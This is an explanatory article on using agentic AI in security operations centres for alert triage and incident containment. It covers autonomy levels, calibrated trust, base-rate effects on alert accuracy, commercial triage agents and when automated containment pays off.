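# Agentic AI in Security Incident Response and How Far Practitioners Trust Its Decisions

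## What incident response involves and what makes an AI system agentic

Incident response is the work an organisation does once it has confirmed an attack on its computer systems. It consists of stopping the attack from spreading, removing the attacker, restoring what they damaged and reporting what happened. It usually starts in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Some SOCs now hand part of this work to agentic AI, meaning systems that use a language model to choose each step from the results of earlier ones and that act through software tools. The risk of trusting such a system depends on its task, because a wrong alert summary wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, whereas a wrong order to disconnect a server can halt a business.

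### The phases of response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guidance on the subject, Special Publication 800-61. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which is Revision 3 of that guidance, replace the four phases of the 2012 edition. Those ran in a circle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The new model uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Three of them make up the response itself:

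- Detect: find possible attacks and analyse them.
- Respond: act on a confirmed incident, which includes containing it and removing its causes.
- Recover: restore the affected systems and check that they work.

The other three functions are preparation. Govern covers policy and authority, Identify covers knowing one's own risks, and Protect covers safeguards. Lessons from every function feed a continuous improvement process, whereas the old model left them to the end. Nelson and colleagues attribute the change to workload. In 2012, incidents were fairly rare and a team usually resolved each one within a day or two. Now they are frequent, and recovery can take weeks or months.

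### One alert from detection to closure

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, someone logs in to an accounts-payable clerk's account at 2:10 a.m. from a country where the company has no staff. Four minutes later, they set up a rule that forwards incoming invoices to an outside address.

The company's SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from the mail server, the login service and the staff laptops, and checks them against detection rules. This pair of events matches one rule, so the SIEM raises an alert. Alerts also reach a SOC by other routes. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the yearly survey by the training organisation SANS, found that 86% of respondents named alerts from security software on laptops and servers as a trigger for a response, 78% automated SIEM alerts and 77% reports from users.

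A tier 1 analyst picks up the alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a common division of labour in which tier 1 does the first triage, tier 2 investigates and escalates, and tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and does forensics. Triage means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or must go to a higher tier. The tier 1 analyst checks whether the clerk is travelling and whether the address belongs to a known remote-access service, then judges the alert benign, malicious or uncertain. Most alerts go no further than tier 1, but the analyst escalates this one to tier 2.

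The senior analyst at tier 2 works out the sequence of events, including how the attacker got the password, which messages the attacker opened, and whether any other account logged in from the same address. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search at this point can leave the incident running undetected on other machines. When the facts meet the organisation's criteria, the analyst declares an incident.

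Then somebody has to authorise containment, which here means disabling the clerk's account and ending its open sessions. The NIST guidance lets each organisation choose who does this but recommends that its policy name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. It adds that senior leadership may keep the decision on high-impact steps, such as shutting down a critical service. So a lead analyst might lock the clerk out on her own authority but need an executive's approval before shutting down the payment system. A team sometimes delays containment to watch the attacker and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues recommend discussing this with the legal department first, because the attacker may use the time to get further in.

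After containment, the team deletes the forwarding rule, resets the clerk's credentials, confirms that the account is clean, and returns it to the clerk. The team then writes the after-action report and closes the ticket.

In practice, teams don't always divide the work this neatly. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 53% of organisations had one team for both detection and response, while 44% had separate teams. In a small company, the same person may well investigate an incident and authorise the response.

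### Why teams want automation

Security teams receive more alerts than they can read. A 2026 Ponemon Institute survey, summarised in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), found that the average organisation receives 4,330 alerts a day and has seven staff to manage them. That leaves each person less than a minute per alert in an eight-hour day, and the staff investigated 37% of alerts. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026), based on research with the analyst firm Omdia, reports that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. The figure was 28% in a survey of 250 security professionals by the vendor Prophet Security, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), and 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident.

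The range from 28% to 63% is wide, and respondents probably define "investigated" differently. A security software vendor also backed each of the three surveys (Crogl, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, commissioned Ponemon's). The workload calculation doesn't depend on the vendors, though. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), also a sponsored paper, uses the example of an organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day and spends ten minutes on each. That requires 750 hours of work a day, or about 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break.

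Nearly all of that effort would go on harmless events. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Although the figure comes from a single site, it shows why better detection alone doesn't fix the problem. Suppose 10,000 alerts contain one real attack, and a screening tool catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts. It would flag about 101 alerts, only one of them real. Statisticians call the mistake of expecting better than this the base-rate fallacy.

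People who spend their shifts on such a queue get worse at it. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds what the site can tolerate. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming for high-severity alerts, or relying too heavily on a tool's severity scores. The last habit shows that overreliance on automated judgments in SOCs predates agents.

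Responders are also under pressure to act quickly. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first entry to other systems, an interval known as "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. Defenders are often slower. In Lemon's survey, 40% of organisations said they typically go from detection to scoping or containment within minutes, 38% said within hours, and only 3% said within seconds, down from 8% a year before.

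*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, puts the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. But such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The interval is short largely because the first group now installs the second group's malware during the break-in, which leaves defenders no time to intervene between the two steps. In 2025 the median time that attackers stayed in a network rose from 11 days to 14, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. In those intrusions the difficulty is detecting the attacker, and faster containment would have changed little. Speed is therefore a strong argument for automatic containment of a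 few fast-moving kinds of attack, but for slow ones there is a better case for automating the investigation.

### Playbooks, assistants and agents

Security teams already automate a good deal, and the useful way to separate the kinds is to ask who picks the next step.

In a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system, an engineer chooses the steps in advance. A playbook is a procedure for one type of incident, and SOAR software runs a scripted version of it, the same way every time. For the clerk's case, the script might look up the login address on a list of known bad addresses, check a travel calendar, and disable the account if the address is on the list and the clerk isn't travelling. If the attacker logs in through a home broadband line in the clerk's own city, no condition matches and the script stops. Lemon found that 76% of organisations use predefined playbooks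 to automate the path from detection to response. But only 13% fully automate their response, down from 16%, while 66% automate it in part. He thinks the decline is likely due to caution about false positives and harm to the business.

With a chat assistant, the analyst chooses each step. She might ask which other accounts logged in from the same address, and a language model answers, perhaps by writing the log query for her. The assistant doesn't investigate those accounts unless she asks.

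An agent chooses its own steps rather than following a sequence written in advance. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system whose core decision module is a language model that plans, invokes tools, acts in an outside environment, observes the result and adapts what it does next. Given the clerk's alert and the goal of explaining it, an agent might read the login record, notice the forwarding rule, search the mailbox for a phishing message, find that two colleagues received the same message and then examine their accounts. Each request it makes to another system, such as a log query or an order to lock an account, is a tool call.

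These distinctions are less clear in products. A SOAR script may use a language model to summarise an alert in one step, but this does not make the script more agentic, because the order of steps stays the same whatever the summary contains.

### Degrees of autonomy

Being agentic is different from being autonomous. A SOAR script can lock an account at night without human approval, even though it makes no choices of its own. An agent that chooses every query in a long investigation can have no power to change anything. Shahriar and colleagues similarly note that their scale of autonomy measures the authority designers give a system, and that two systems at opposite ends of it may run on the same model.

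Four degrees cover the arrangements that matter in a SOC.

| Degree | What the agent may do in the clerk's case | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports | Query logs, describe what happened, give a verdict | A person decides everything that follows |
| Proposes actions | Also draft the order to disable the account | A person approves before anything happens (human in the loop) |
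| Acts within set bounds | Disable an ordinary staff account, but not an executive's account or a server | A person supervises and can stop or reverse the action (human on the loop) |
| Acts freely | Choose and carry out any containment step its access permits | A person reviews the action afterwards |

Shahriar and colleagues use a four-level scale of autonomy. A Level 0 system only makes recommendations, a Level 1 system acts as a copilot for a human operator, a Level 2 system works independently but needs approval at critical points, and a Level 3 system operates end to end with little or no human intervention. The scale doesn't line up exactly with the table, since Level 0 already includes proposing an action. In their survey of 274 papers, they found that agents for defence are less autonomous than agents for attack and often need human approval.

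One organisation can use several degrees of autonomy at once. It might let an agent quarantine a suspicious email without approval but require approval before the same agent isolates a database server. Automated action on machines predates AI agents. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security tools quarantine malware or move an infected machine to an isolated network automatically, provided that human responders can still choose containment steps manually. An agent also selects which step the case calls for.

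An agent that only reads and reports still makes a decision with consequences if its "benign" verdict closes an alert and no person looks at it. Such an agent belongs in at least the third row of the table, not at the lowest degree, even if it never touches an account.

### Trust, reliance and error

Trust is the belief that the agent will do a task well. An analyst may trust the agent on phishing emails but not on cloud servers. Her trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the agent actually is on the given task.

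Reliance means acting on the agent's output, such as closing a phishing alert because the agent classified it as benign. It can occur without trust, and vice versa. An analyst with forty alerts waiting may close one based on the output of an agent she doubts, while a colleague who trusts the same agent may repeat its checks because the rules require it. Survey answers about trust are therefore weak evidence of how analysts act on shift.

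Over-reliance is accepting an agent's output without the checking that its error rate calls for. Suppose one in twenty of the agent's benign verdicts on login alerts is wrong, and an analyst closes every alert marked benign without reading it. She is over-relying on the agent even in the nineteen cases where the verdict is correct. Crowley stresses this danger, arguing that the biggest AI risk in a SOC is less a bad tool than "an analyst who trusts one". He worries most about staff who produce results they cannot validate.

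A false positive is a harmless event that the agent judges malicious, as when the clerk really is on holiday and the agent locks her out. A false negative is an attack that the agent judges harmless, as when the login is the attacker's but the agent attributes it to a holiday and closes the alert. SOC analysts also use "false positive" more loosely, for any alert that the SIEM raises over harmless activity, and an agent that dismisses such an alert has made no error.

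The team also tends to discover wrongful blocks sooner than missed attacks. A clerk who can't log in phones the help desk within the hour, but the team may find out about a missed attacker weeks later or never. An agent can therefore look better from inside the SOC than it is. High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, an agent that labels every alert benign is right 99.99% of the time and misses every attack.

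## How an agent investigates an alert and carries out a response

To investigate an alert, an agent repeatedly reviews the evidence it has, picks a query, sends it to another system and reads the result. It stops when it has enough evidence for a verdict or reaches a limit on time or steps.

### The loop of reasoning and tool calls

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting", gave this cycle its best-known form. Before each action, the language model writes a "thought" about what it knows and what is missing. It then takes an action, such as a search, and receives the resulting text, called an "observation".

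In their notation, the model has a context at step t, made up of everything so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here each o is an observation and each a is an action. The model picks its next action according to a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each action in that context. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A, the tool calls, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all texts. A thought is an action in L, which adds to the context but changes nothing in the outside world. Because the policy depends only on the context, a log entry that never enters the context can't affect the verdict, but any text in the context can, including text that an attacker wrote.

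Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a simple Wikipedia search tool. On a fact-checking task, ReAct was right 60.9% of the time, against 56.3% for reasoning without searches and 58.9% for searches without written thoughts. On questions that needed two or more articles, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. In a hand-labelled sample of wrong answers, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without searching and for none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same step, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Search made the model less likely to invent facts, but its answers depended on the quality of its queries.

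It is less clear whether an agent's written thoughts improve its performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in a text game of household tasks to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test problems. Performance didn't depend on interleaving thoughts with actions, or on what the thoughts contained. This result doesn't measure the accuracy of today's SOC agents, but it gives analysts a reason to check an agent's queries and their results before relying on its explanation.

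Shahriar and colleagues divide the loop more finely, into perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip planning and reflection. An agent may repeat the middle stages many times in one case.

### A constructed example: impossible travel

An "impossible travel" rule fires when one account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to travel between them in the time between logins. In this hypothetical example, a sales manager's account logs in from Lisbon at 09:02 and from Singapore at 09:41, both in Lisbon time. The cities are about 11,900 km apart, so the trip would require a speed of about 18,000 km/h. The SIEM raises an alert at 09:42.

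An impossible journey doesn't prove an attack. The rule infers location from internet addresses, and a VPN (virtual private network) can produce the same pattern by sending a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. The agent has to find out whether the second login came from the manager using a VPN or from somebody else.

| Query | Result | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who owns the two internet addresses? | Lisbon is the company's office. Singapore is a hosting firm, and some of its customers run VPN services. | Both explanations remain possible. The agent needs to know whether one device made both logins. |
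| 2. Which device and login method did each session use? | Lisbon: the manager's registered laptop, with a password and a phone prompt. Singapore: an unregistered device, with a copy of the laptop's session token. | A VPN on the laptop doesn't fit. The agent now suspects a stolen token and turns to the laptop. |
| 3. Which programs have run on the laptop since 09:02? | At 09:24, a newly downloaded program read the browser's stored tokens and contacted an outside address. | The laptop is infected, so locking the account won't be enough. The agent checks what the intruder is doing. |
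| 4. What has the Singapore session done? | It searched the mailbox for bank details and downloaded 14 customer files. It is still active. | Containment is urgent. The agent checks how widely it needs to act. |
| 5. Does the program or the Singapore address appear anywhere else in the company? | No matches. | The agent limits its proposal to one account and one laptop. |

A session token is data that a browser stores after a login so the user doesn't have to log in again. Someone who copies the token can often get in without the password or the phone prompt, which is why the login service treated the Singapore login as valid.

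The rest of the investigation depends on the second result. If it had shown the registered laptop in both sessions, the agent would have checked the company's VPN log for a matching entry and, if it found one, closed the alert as benign. A SOAR playbook could run the same queries, but an engineer would have to anticipate each branch.

The third query is the easiest to misread. Suppose the laptop's security software had stopped reporting at 09:10. The search would find no suspicious program, and an agent that took this to mean the laptop was clean would lock the account but leave the laptop alone. Once the help desk restored the account, the manager would log in again and the undetected program would steal the new token. A well-built tool warns the agent that it has no data after 09:10, so the agent doesn't mistake missing records for the absence of an attack.

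At 09:45 the agent writes its verdict: malicious, with high confidence. It attaches the five results and proposes a containment order with two actions:

1. Disable the manager's account and end all its sessions.
2. Isolate the laptop from the network, except for its link to the security software.

A policy check then compares each action with the company's rules, which in this example let the agent disable an ordinary staff account by itself but require a person's approval before it isolates a machine. The agent disables the account at 09:46 and queries the login service again to confirm that the Singapore session has ended. An analyst reads the third result and approves the isolation at 09:53. Disabling the account first prevents the manager from logging in from the infected laptop during those seven minutes. This order stops further theft, but the customer files are already gone, and the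 team still has to remove the program, reset the password and find out what the files contained.

### The parts behind the loop

The language model chooses the queries and writes the verdict, but it is only one part of the system, and one product can use several models. CrowdStrike (2025) reports that it uses small language models for frequent, well-defined tasks, larger ones for complex reasoning across several sources, and conventional machine learning or fixed rules where they work better. It says that running the largest model on every task would be too slow and expensive for a SOC.

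The tool layer holds the credentials and turns the model's request into a query or command that another system accepts. Some tools only read data, for example by searching logs, looking up an address or listing the programs on a machine. Others make changes, such as ending a session or blocking an address. Closing an alert also counts as a change, since a person may never look at it again.

This division gives a security team firmer control over the agent than an instruction in the prompt does. If the agent's credentials don't permit it to disable accounts, it can't disable them even when its reasoning is wrong. Microsoft recommends giving its triage agent a dedicated identity with only the permissions it needs, and giving the people who monitor the agent equal or higher permissions. Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* gives similar advice and also recommends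 human approval for high-impact actions. In Elastic's own product, fixed workflows handle the response actions while the agent does the reasoning, though each can call the other.

An agent has two kinds of memory. Case memory holds the queries and results of the current investigation. In a long investigation, it may outgrow what the model can take in at once. The software then has to shorten or drop older material, and may lose an early detail that seemed minor at the time. A longer-term store keeps information between cases, and the agent retrieves whatever resembles the current alert. *Hephaestus* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Guided Response, a Microsoft system that combines triage and recommended actions with a search for similar past incidents.

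In the Lisbon case, retrieval might bring up three earlier impossible-travel alerts on the same account, all closed by analysts as VPN use. That history is useful if the analysts were right, but if one of the alerts was a missed attack, the mistake carries over to the new case. Microsoft has some controls on what its agent learns from past phishing alerts. An analyst can correct a verdict and explain why, but the correction enters the agent's memory only if the analyst chooses to use it for teaching. The software also shows the lesson it has drawn from the comment and checks for conflicts with earlier feedback.

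The policy check works best as ordinary software outside the model. It takes a proposed action, the action's target and sometimes the agent's confidence, then allows the action, refuses it or requests approval. The agent's permissions limit what it can ever do, and the policy narrows that in each case. In the Lisbon example, the agent had permission to isolate the laptop, but the policy made it wait for an analyst.

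### One agent or several

A single agent can run the whole loop, or a team of agents can divide it by role. Shahriar and colleagues found that the most common arrangement for teams is "planner-executor", in which one agent breaks the task into parts and others carry them out, although most systems in the field still use a single agent. CORTEX, a multi-agent triage system in their survey, uses separate agents to analyse behaviour, collect evidence and reason about that evidence, and it reduced false alerts more than single-agent baselines did. Another multi-agent system in the survey, IRCopilot, copies the roles of a human response team to lose less context and invent fewer findings.

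CrowdStrike has moved in this direction too. Smith (2026), in *CrowdStrike Agentic SOC Adds Coordinated Multi-Agent AI*, reports that the company's specialist agents now investigate laptops, identities, cloud services and networks at the same time, share context and work towards a common verdict. On the impossible-travel alert, one agent could examine the laptop while another examined the login, without waiting for the second query. The drawback is that the system would search the laptop on every such alert, including those that checking the VPN log would have resolved.

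Elastic recommends using one agent that loads instructions and tools as a task requires, instead of splitting a SOC's work among many agents for separate domains. Traceability is a good reason to consider this design. Suppose the agent that looks up IP addresses reports that a Singapore address belongs to a VPN provider, when the record showed only a hosting firm with some VPN customers. The agent that writes the verdict never sees the original record, and an analyst has to search the messages between the agents to find the error. Shahriar and colleagues likewise note that a team of agents allows specialisation and parallel work but makes behaviour harder to trace to any one component. The better design probably depends on the alert. Several agents make sense for an intrusion that spans many systems but seem excessive for a suspicious email.

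### Weighing containment against its cost

Neither design settles which containment action to take, and the action that stops an attacker may also stop the business. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, propose a system that puts a number on both effects. It first groups related alerts and adds context, such as the user's privileges and the importance of the machine. A language model then suggests several explanations, each with a confidence score. Another component checks them against a map of the network and its permissions, and discards any that the map rules out. Finally, the system ranks the possible responses by this formula:

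Score = (α × containment) − (β × business impact)

The organisation sets the weights α and β to reflect its tolerance for risk. After the ranking, a policy check sends responses with a high projected impact to an analyst and lets the others proceed.

Roy and Singh demonstrated the system on one case, in which an attacker uses a finance employee's stolen credentials to reach a database server that the employee has never used. They took a sample of 5,000 events from the login records of Los Alamos National Laboratory and built an artificial network of 50 nodes. GPT-4 proposed the explanations. With α at 0.7 and β at 0.3, the responses scored as follows:

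| Response | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the employee's workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the employee's account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Monitor only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

The whole process took about 506 milliseconds, including 480 for the language model. All responses ran in dry-run mode, so none changed a live system, and the impact values came from simplified rules of thumb. The test shows that the parts can work together quickly, but Roy and Singh report no error rate over a set of known attacks and harmless events, so it is unclear how often the system would choose correctly.

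It doesn't test the central trade-off either. Isolating the workstation has both the higher containment value and the lower business impact of the two strong responses, so it scores higher than disabling the account whatever positive weights the organisation picks. A harder case would involve a machine that the company can't do without. If the impact of isolation rose from 0.15 to 1.0 and nothing else changed, its score would fall to 0.344, and the formula would recommend disabling the account instead, at 0.498. But isolation would still score more than three times as high as monitoring. If the attacker controlled the machine without using an account that the company could disable, leaving only those two options, the formula would recommend disconnecting the company's most important machine, and only the policy check could prevent it.

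The formula also has no term for the probability that an attack is happening at all, unless the containment value already reflects it. In the demonstration, the model gave a harmless misconfiguration a confidence of 0.21, and the network check then discarded that explanation because the map showed no service or task linked to the employee. This check is sensible as long as the map is right, but if a company had set up a new service without updating its records, the check would discard the true explanation and leave only attacks as explanations. Roy and Singh stress that the network and privilege data must stay current.

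### What commercial agents do

The documentation of commercial products describes more modest powers than the word "autonomous" suggests, although customers can extend them.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears. Without needing approval, it classifies and resolves alerts it judges to be false positives, but it leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the alert malicious. The permissions Microsoft lists let it read security data and manage alerts, but not lock accounts or isolate machines. Its established use is triaging phishing reported by users, while identity and cloud alerts are in preview. It supports only three kinds of identity alert, not including impossible travel: password spraying (trying common passwords on many accounts), an account compromised that way, and a suspicious inbox rule like the one in the payable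 clerk's case.

Other parts of Microsoft Defender, the security suite that contains this agent, do carry out containment. In a separate announcement, Microsoft says Defender can automatically disable compromised accounts and revoke their sessions on GitHub, where programmers store code. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Enhances Identity Security with AI-Driven Threat Detection and Response* describes another function that predicts an attacker's next move and automatically applies protections against it. A customer who wants to know which actions can happen without approval therefore has to check the whole suite, not just the triage agent's permissions.

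Google's agent also begins without a request, and Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes the stages of its investigation. The agent first looks for signs that the alert is harmless and stops if the risk is low. Otherwise it collects threat intelligence, related network activity and the sequence of programs run on the machine, then chooses further searches based on what it has found. It gives an analyst a verdict, a confidence level and suggested next steps. By default the agent waits five minutes after an alert so that late log entries can arrive, and the investigation then takes 60 seconds on average. That is fast compared with manual work, but the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's 2025 figures moved to a second system in 27 seconds.

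The customer can connect this verdict to a playbook that acts on it. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* gives an example with three branches. A true positive leads to remediation, such as isolating the machine or blocking the user. A false positive with high confidence closes the alert, and one with low or medium confidence goes to an analyst. The example playbook closes an alert only when confidence is high, but it can isolate a machine at any confidence level. That may suit an organisation that fears missed attacks more than interruptions. A hospital would probably also want a confidence threshold or an approval step before remediation, which the customer can add. Google promises on its product page, *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations*, that analysts keep control of critical, high-impact actions, but in practice this depends on how the customer builds the playbook.

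CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI has a triage agent that returns a verdict, a confidence score and a recommendation to close or escalate. A second agent investigates escalated cases by working through a series of questions, which analysts can reorder, correct or add to. CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* states that Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default. Its prebuilt agents produce information, summaries and recommendations, and an authorised member of the customer's team must configure any action that would change the customer's systems. The customer can let such an action run without approval or require approval each time. In an earlier announcement, CrowdStrike (2025) gave the example of a workflow that uses a triage result and company policy to decide whether to contain a device.

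All three companies publish performance figures that come from the companies themselves or their customers. Microsoft claims that its phishing agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone. A reader can't derive an error rate from this without knowing how many attacks the agent missed and how many harmless messages it flagged. Google's figures mostly concern speed. According to TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, the company counts more than five million investigated alerts and puts the typical manual analysis at half an hour. The quality measure in Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* is "verdict alignment", meaning agreement between the agent and a human analyst who investigates the same alert.

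CrowdStrike's reported decision accuracy, above 98%, is also a measure of agreement. It is the share of triage decisions that match those of Falcon Complete, the company's own team of analysts, who monitor and respond to attacks for customers. CrowdStrike trains the agent on that team's decisions, so the figure measures how well the agent imitates these analysts on CrowdStrike's own detections. If the agent and the analysts both dismiss a real attack, the agent's decision counts as accurate. The team also uses the agent in its daily work, and CrowdStrike doesn't state whether the analysts in the comparison decided before seeing the agent's decisions. At 4,500 alerts a day, 2% disagreement would be 90 alerts, and the figure doesn't show how many of those would be missed attacks.

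The company is more careful in its claims about time saved. It says triage saves at least five minutes per detection and the investigating agent replaces more than ten minutes of manual effort, but it cautions in footnotes that results vary and that the investigation itself may not be ten minutes shorter. Its claims of 70% less manual effort and 90% less response time come from customers' own assessments in case studies.

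## Theory: when trust in an automated decision is warranted

An agent that agrees with human analysts on 98% of alerts may warrant trust for one job but not another, depending on how rare real attacks are, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone can check the agent's work without repeating it. Most of the theory is older than language models. Researchers developed it for autopilots, factory controls and warning systems, where people already had to supervise machines that were usually right.

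### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in automation*, a review of that research, Lee and See (2004) name operators' confidence in their own skill as one reason their reliance on automation can differ from their trust in it. They also give examples of too much and too little trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. They also describe "abuse", in which managers automate a job without regard for the remaining operators, who are left with whatever tasks were not automated. A SOC would do this if it gave every investigation to an agent and left its analysts only to approve the agent's decisions.

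A single level of trust is too coarse for an agent that does many things. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely a person's trust follows differences in the machine's ability, "functional specificity" for whether that trust varies between functions, and "temporal specificity" for whether it changes with the situation over time. An analyst might trust the agent's address lookups but doubt its reconstruction of an intrusion. If her trust were also temporally specific, she would trust the agent less in the hour after a laptop stops sending logs.

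These distinctions matter for language models because their abilities are uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that excel at some difficult tasks yet struggle with seemingly simpler ones, such as recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. An agent's success on hard cases is therefore weak evidence that it will handle easy ones.

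Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine has achieved), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A vendor's accuracy figure is evidence of performance, and the agent's list of queries is evidence of process. Purpose, which is easy to forget, limits where that evidence applies. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, supports only three kinds of identity alert, so a good record on those is no reason to trust it on an impossible-travel alert. Trust based on only one of these grounds also tends to be more fragile than trust based on several.

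### Trusting an agent to gather evidence but not to act

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the accounts payable clerk's case, an agent might collect the login records by itself and suggest an explanation for an analyst to review, but have no power to disable the account.

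Accepting that arrangement is consistent, because a mistaken query does far less harm than a mistaken containment order. Errors in earlier steps also carry over into the action. If an agent gets the collection, the analysis and the choice of action each right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and nothing later corrects them, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

Taking people out of the last stage can also make it harder to recover when the automation fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation. They benefited most when the machine carried out the chosen action, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, removing people from that stage made recovery worse. More generally, according to slides from NASA, a higher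 degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it doesn't. The slides argue that transparency can reduce these problems by helping the operator follow what is going on. In a SOC, this would mean showing analysts the case as it develops and not just the finished order.

The analyst also needs some trust in the agent to let it gather evidence. If the agent never searches the clerk's mailbox, she decides without knowing about the forwarding rule, and her control over the final step won't correct the omission.

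### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, 10 of them malicious. Its agent catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless alerts. On average, it flags:

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 attacks
- 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 harmless alerts

That makes about 29 flags, of which about 32% are real. Although the agent classifies about 98% of all alerts correctly, about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. People who commit the base-rate fallacy overlook this effect.

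In general, if b is the share of alerts that are attacks (the base rate), s is the share of attacks that the agent catches and f is the share of harmless alerts that it wrongly flags, then

P(attack | flag) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Keeping the same agent and changing only the base rate gives these results:

| Attacks per 1,000 alerts | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 500 | 98% |
| 100 | 84% |
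| 10 | 32% |
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% |

The top row could describe a product demonstration in which half the alerts are attacks. The bottom row uses the rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large SOC. A buyer who saw only the demonstration would badly overestimate how often the agent's flags are right in actual use.

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of flags that are real. If the agent in the main example caught all 10, that share would rise from 32% to 34%, whereas halving its false flags would raise it to 49%. But making the agent stricter, the usual way to reduce false flags, also makes it miss more attacks.

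Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* shows that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it sounds, because collisions are rare. People respond by ignoring it, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls the cry-wolf effect. That paper cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who found that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Parasuraman and Riley also name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blame designers who set the alarm without considering the base rate.

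The agent's benign verdicts are much more reliable than its flags. It leaves about 971 alerts unflagged, and on average 0.5 of these are attacks, or one in roughly 1,900. An analyst can reasonably place a lot of trust in the agent when it clears an alert, but much less when it flags one. The missed attacks may still matter more than all the false flags together, so error rates alone can't determine what the agent should do.

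### When to act without approval

A flag that is probably false can still justify action if acting is cheap and waiting is expensive. Let p be the probability of an attack, L the loss avoided by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting against something harmless. Acting at once gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It pays on average when

pL > (1 − p)C

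which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The flags in the example have a p of about 32%. With invented costs in dollars, the rule gives different answers for two actions:

| Action | C | L | Threshold | Act without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock an account | 200 | 20,000 | about 1% | Yes |
| Isolate a server | 50,000 | 100,000 | about 33% | No, narrowly |

Locking an account on every flag gains about $6,350 per flag on average, even though two-thirds of the locked-out users did nothing wrong. Isolating a server on every flag loses about $1,365 per flag on average. An organisation can therefore sensibly let an agent lock accounts by itself but not isolate servers, even though the evidence is identical in both cases.

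Unlike Roy and Singh's score, this rule centres on the probability of an attack. L depends on the SOC's staffing as much as on the attacker. If an analyst can answer in two minutes, waiting costs little. At 3 a.m., with nobody on shift, the wait might double L for the server to $200,000, and the threshold would fall to 20%. The agent should then isolate the server at night, even though it should ask an analyst first during the day. If the team can reconnect a server within minutes, a mistaken isolation costs less, so C and the threshold both fall.

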